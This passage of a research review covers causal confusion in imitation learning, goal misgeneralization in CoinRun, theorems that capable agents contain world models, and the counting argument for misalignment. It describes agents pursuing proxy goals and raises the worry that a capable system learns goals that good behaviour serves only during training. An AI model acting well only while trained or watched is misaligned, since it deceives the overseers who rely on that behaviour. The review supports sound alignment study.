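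They tested this on two standard control problems and three Atari games by adding the previous action to what the network could observe. With the same design and the same demonstrations, the networks that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In the game Pong, they were better at predicting the expert's actions on held-out data but worse at playing. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game, where some networks saw the car's recent path:

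| | Saw recent path | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The counts of interventions and collisions varied widely, but all three measures of driving point the same way.

De Haan and colleagues propose solving this by experiment. They train one network while hiding a random subset of the n observed variables and indicating which ones are hidden. This produces 2ⁿ policies (rules for choosing actions), one for each guess about which variables the expert uses. They let some of these policies act and estimate from the rewards which variables help and which hurt performance. On the two control problems, a few tens of episodes closed most of the gap. Asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree also helped on these problems, but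 not on the Atari games.

This method works best if each variable has a separate place in the input, and performance fell when the researchers mixed the variables together. They had also deliberately added the misleading variable themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs no experiments, but it deals only with agents that copy their previous action. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), causal confusion is still a hazard. For example, driving networks that can see their own speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Nobody has shown that a fix for one such case transfers to another, and the general remedy, repeatedly asking the expert what to do, takes a lot of the expert's time.

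### An agent that believes its own guesses

The brake light is a distraction that the imitator can see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when the expert knows something that the imitator cannot see. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network trained on many such games, without seeing what the expert knew, correctly learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

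When the network plays, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. It has treated its own choice as evidence about the prize, as it would treat the expert's choice. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ)·P(a | θ) for the expert's choice, and

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) for the agent's own.

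The error can grow with each choice. Suppose the expert is right only 90 per cent of the time, and the agent chooses box 1 without looking inside. If the agent treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes 90 per cent sure that box 1 is the right one and chooses it again with probability 0.82. A second choice of box 1 makes it almost 99 per cent sure, though it still hasn't looked inside. Similarly, a language model could write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, because many restaurants do, and then treat its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

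Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat its observations as evidence and its own actions as interventions, which requires knowing the causal structure. For example, an agent that opens a box would be right to expect the prize there if opening the box made the prize appear. Ortega and colleagues show that a network can learn the distinction if its training includes feedback on what the expert would have done. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this feedback requires access to the expert, not just to recordings.

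The problem disappears if the imitator sees everything that the expert's choices depend on. This helps explain how agents can learn to experiment from passive data. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, an expert faces five variables, A to E, whose causal connections change in every episode. The expert tests each variable in turn, then chooses the best action for raising one of them. The expert starts out knowing no more about the connections than the imitator, so its choices don't depend on hidden knowledge.

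In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was either the best variable for raising E or on the main path to E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. Follow-up tests confirmed that the agent had to intervene, not just observe, to succeed. However, the systems had at most ten variables and no causal loops, and the demonstrations came from a nearly optimal expert.

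Explanations can also resolve ambiguity that rewards leave. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert who picked the odd object out of a group. That object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the demonstrations didn't show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained with explanations about colour or texture chose by those features instead.

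### Moving the coin

An agent can also learn from reward, by trying actions and adjusting its policy towards those that earn more. Its data then include the results of its own interventions, but only in the situations that training provides. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In this video game, a character starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was always at the right-hand end of their training levels, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin.

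The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have.

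Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. An agent that always goes right and completes all the other levels still averages at least 9.8 points, compared with 10 for one that always reaches the coin. This small difference in reward was enough for training to favour going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level also found coins elsewhere.

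"Go right" is only one description of what the agent had learned. The training method uses two networks, a critic that predicts future reward and an actor that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right rather than to stay by the wall, even though the critic's predictions guide its training.

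An agent can learn an easier goal than the intended one even when the training rewards favour the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese in the top right-hand corner, then let its position vary over a larger and larger region around that corner. Going to the corner no longer always worked, but agents continued to rely on it until the region was quite large.

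### What a robust agent must know

The CoinRun agent failed when its environment changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that has low regret after each of a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Regret is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible.

The earlier diet example shows how this works. An agent bets on whether a person has high or normal blood pressure. With probability p, an official has put the person on a diet with many vegetables. Otherwise the person has taken a drug that always causes high blood pressure. The agent knows p but not which of these happened. In the true model, 46.9 per cent of people on this diet have high blood pressure, so the overall chance is

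0.469·p + (1 − p).

The probability of "high" is above one half when p is below 0.941, so the agent should bet "high" below that point and "normal" above it. An agent that relied on network 1, which fits the observed table perfectly but gives 37.5 per cent for the diet, would switch at p = 0.8. Just above 0.8, it would win 42.5 per cent of its bets instead of the 57.5 per cent it could have won.

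Anyone who watches the agent bet can calculate the effect of the diet from the point where the agent switches. If the agent's chance of winning is never more than one percentage point below the best possible, it must switch between 0.932 and 0.951, which puts the figure for the diet between 46.3 and 47.4 per cent. In their general proof, Richens and Everitt also mix interventions and look for the points where the best decision changes. For an agent with no regret, these points determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence the reward. If the agent has a little regret, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected.

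The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well after changes to any variable in the environment, including variables it can't see, and after random mixtures of such changes. It may know which change has occurred, but it gets no further training.
- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment. An agent for which one action is always best has no need of a model.
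- The agent's decision must not affect the environment on which the reward depends. This allows classifying images or diagnosing patients, but not playing CoinRun.
- A set of finely balanced environments of measure zero is exempt.

Richens and Everitt expect the third condition can be dropped, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, drops it. The first condition is harder to satisfy, because few agents face changes to everything around them.

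The theorem is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because it assumes that the agent performs well, without explaining how the agent came to do so. No agent could tell from the original table of diets and blood pressures whether to switch at 0.8 or 0.941. Richens and Everitt conclude that if the training data do not identify the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't adapt to all the changes.

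### One environment, many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change the state of the environment. They keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities P for where each action leads. The agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "go to the engineer, then raise the alarm", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

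The proof again uses bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed with probability 0.3, and its goal is one of two things: press the left button and then have at most k successes in 100 attempts, or press the right button and then have more than k. A competent robot presses right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches near k = 30, which reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate of this kind has an error of at most

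√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. The result does not apply to agents that consider only the next step. Their choices may show which of two actions is more likely to work, but not how likely either is.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan. The model may omit some causal relations. If two variables change at the same time, an agent can achieve all its goals by predicting them together, without knowing which affects the other. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

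Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent meets the condition on performance. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal policy that depends only on the current state and the goal violates the bound on some sufficiently long goal. They instead propose guarantees for individual transitions, which allow an agent to have an accurate model of the steps it needs and a poor model of everything else. Their procedure checks the agent against the true probability, so it suits tests in a known environment.

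This objection is less damaging than it sounds. Richens and colleagues allow agents with memory, and their proof uses only n particular goals. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only low average regret. It also covers agents that choose at random and, with a weaker conclusion, agents that see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to both kinds of agent and reduces the number of goals it needs.

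Nayebi also proves that an agent can choose perfectly on all these goals without containing the answers to counterfactual questions, just as perfect trials of both diets left such questions unanswered.

### Counting goals

An agent's knowledge of how the world works does not determine its goal. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any reward that depends on the modelled variables. An agent could therefore have a perfect model of every CoinRun level and use it to go right rather than to get the coin.

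This matters for AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want. One argument for expecting misalignment is that good behaviour in training fits a great many goals besides the one the designers intended. For a capable system, these include goals that good behaviour serves only while the system is in training. By this argument, if few of the goals that fit are acceptable, training will probably produce an unacceptable one.

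Critics reply that inductive bias determines which goal the agent learns, so training does not pick one at random. Most functions that fit a set of training photographs fail on new ones, so the same kind of counting would predict that trained image classifiers fail too, yet they usually succeed. The count also depends on how one divides up the goals. "Go right" is one goal, or many if each way the agent might behave in levels it will never see counts as a separate goal.

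The reply refutes the argument from counting alone, but it gives little reassurance about goals, because the new photographs came from the same distribution as the training photographs and the worry is about situations unlike those in training. In CoinRun, inductive bias led the agent to the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on whether inductive bias leads the agent to a proxy, a goal that matches the intended one only in training. They expect proxies to be common in complex tasks and often easier to learn than the intended goal.

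Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result about Bayesian learners to describe how such a preference could work. They compare a simple solution that fits the data slightly less well with a complex one that fits better. Each solution has an average loss ℓ and a complexity λ, which is lower when a wider range of weights does almost equally well. After n examples, ignoring smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is

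(λ_complex − λ_simple)·log n − n·(ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex).

If the complexities differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the learner favors the simple solution until it has about 9,100 examples. This resembles the maze, where agents kept relying on the corner after it had stopped being a perfect guide. If the losses are equal, as they are when the coin is always at the end, more data strengthens the preference for the simple solution. With a complexity difference of 1, the odds in favor of the simple solution are about 1,000 to 1 after 1,000 examples.

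The formula still relies on counting, but it counts settings of the weights instead of goals. It gives both sides a quantity to measure, but it doesn't show whether the intended goal is the simple solution or the complex one. The formula describes Bayesian learners, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat its application to gradient descent as a hypothesis.

One test would be to estimate λ for two competing goals in small agents, predict which goal training will produce and at what point the preference will reverse, and then train the agents. Accurate predictions would show that inductive bias is predictable enough to be useful. Repeating the training from many random starts would also show how often it leads to each goal. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several starts, which suggests that a strong bias, not chance, determined the goal. But Musat and colleagues (2026)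 found that the random starting weights can determine which mechanism a transformer develops, which suggests that some outcomes do vary by chance.

Any such test must include situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour generally requires observing it in several environments. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test. In CoinRun, the researchers knew they had to move the coin. For a system with many uses, researchers would first have to think of the goals it might have learned instead of the intended one.
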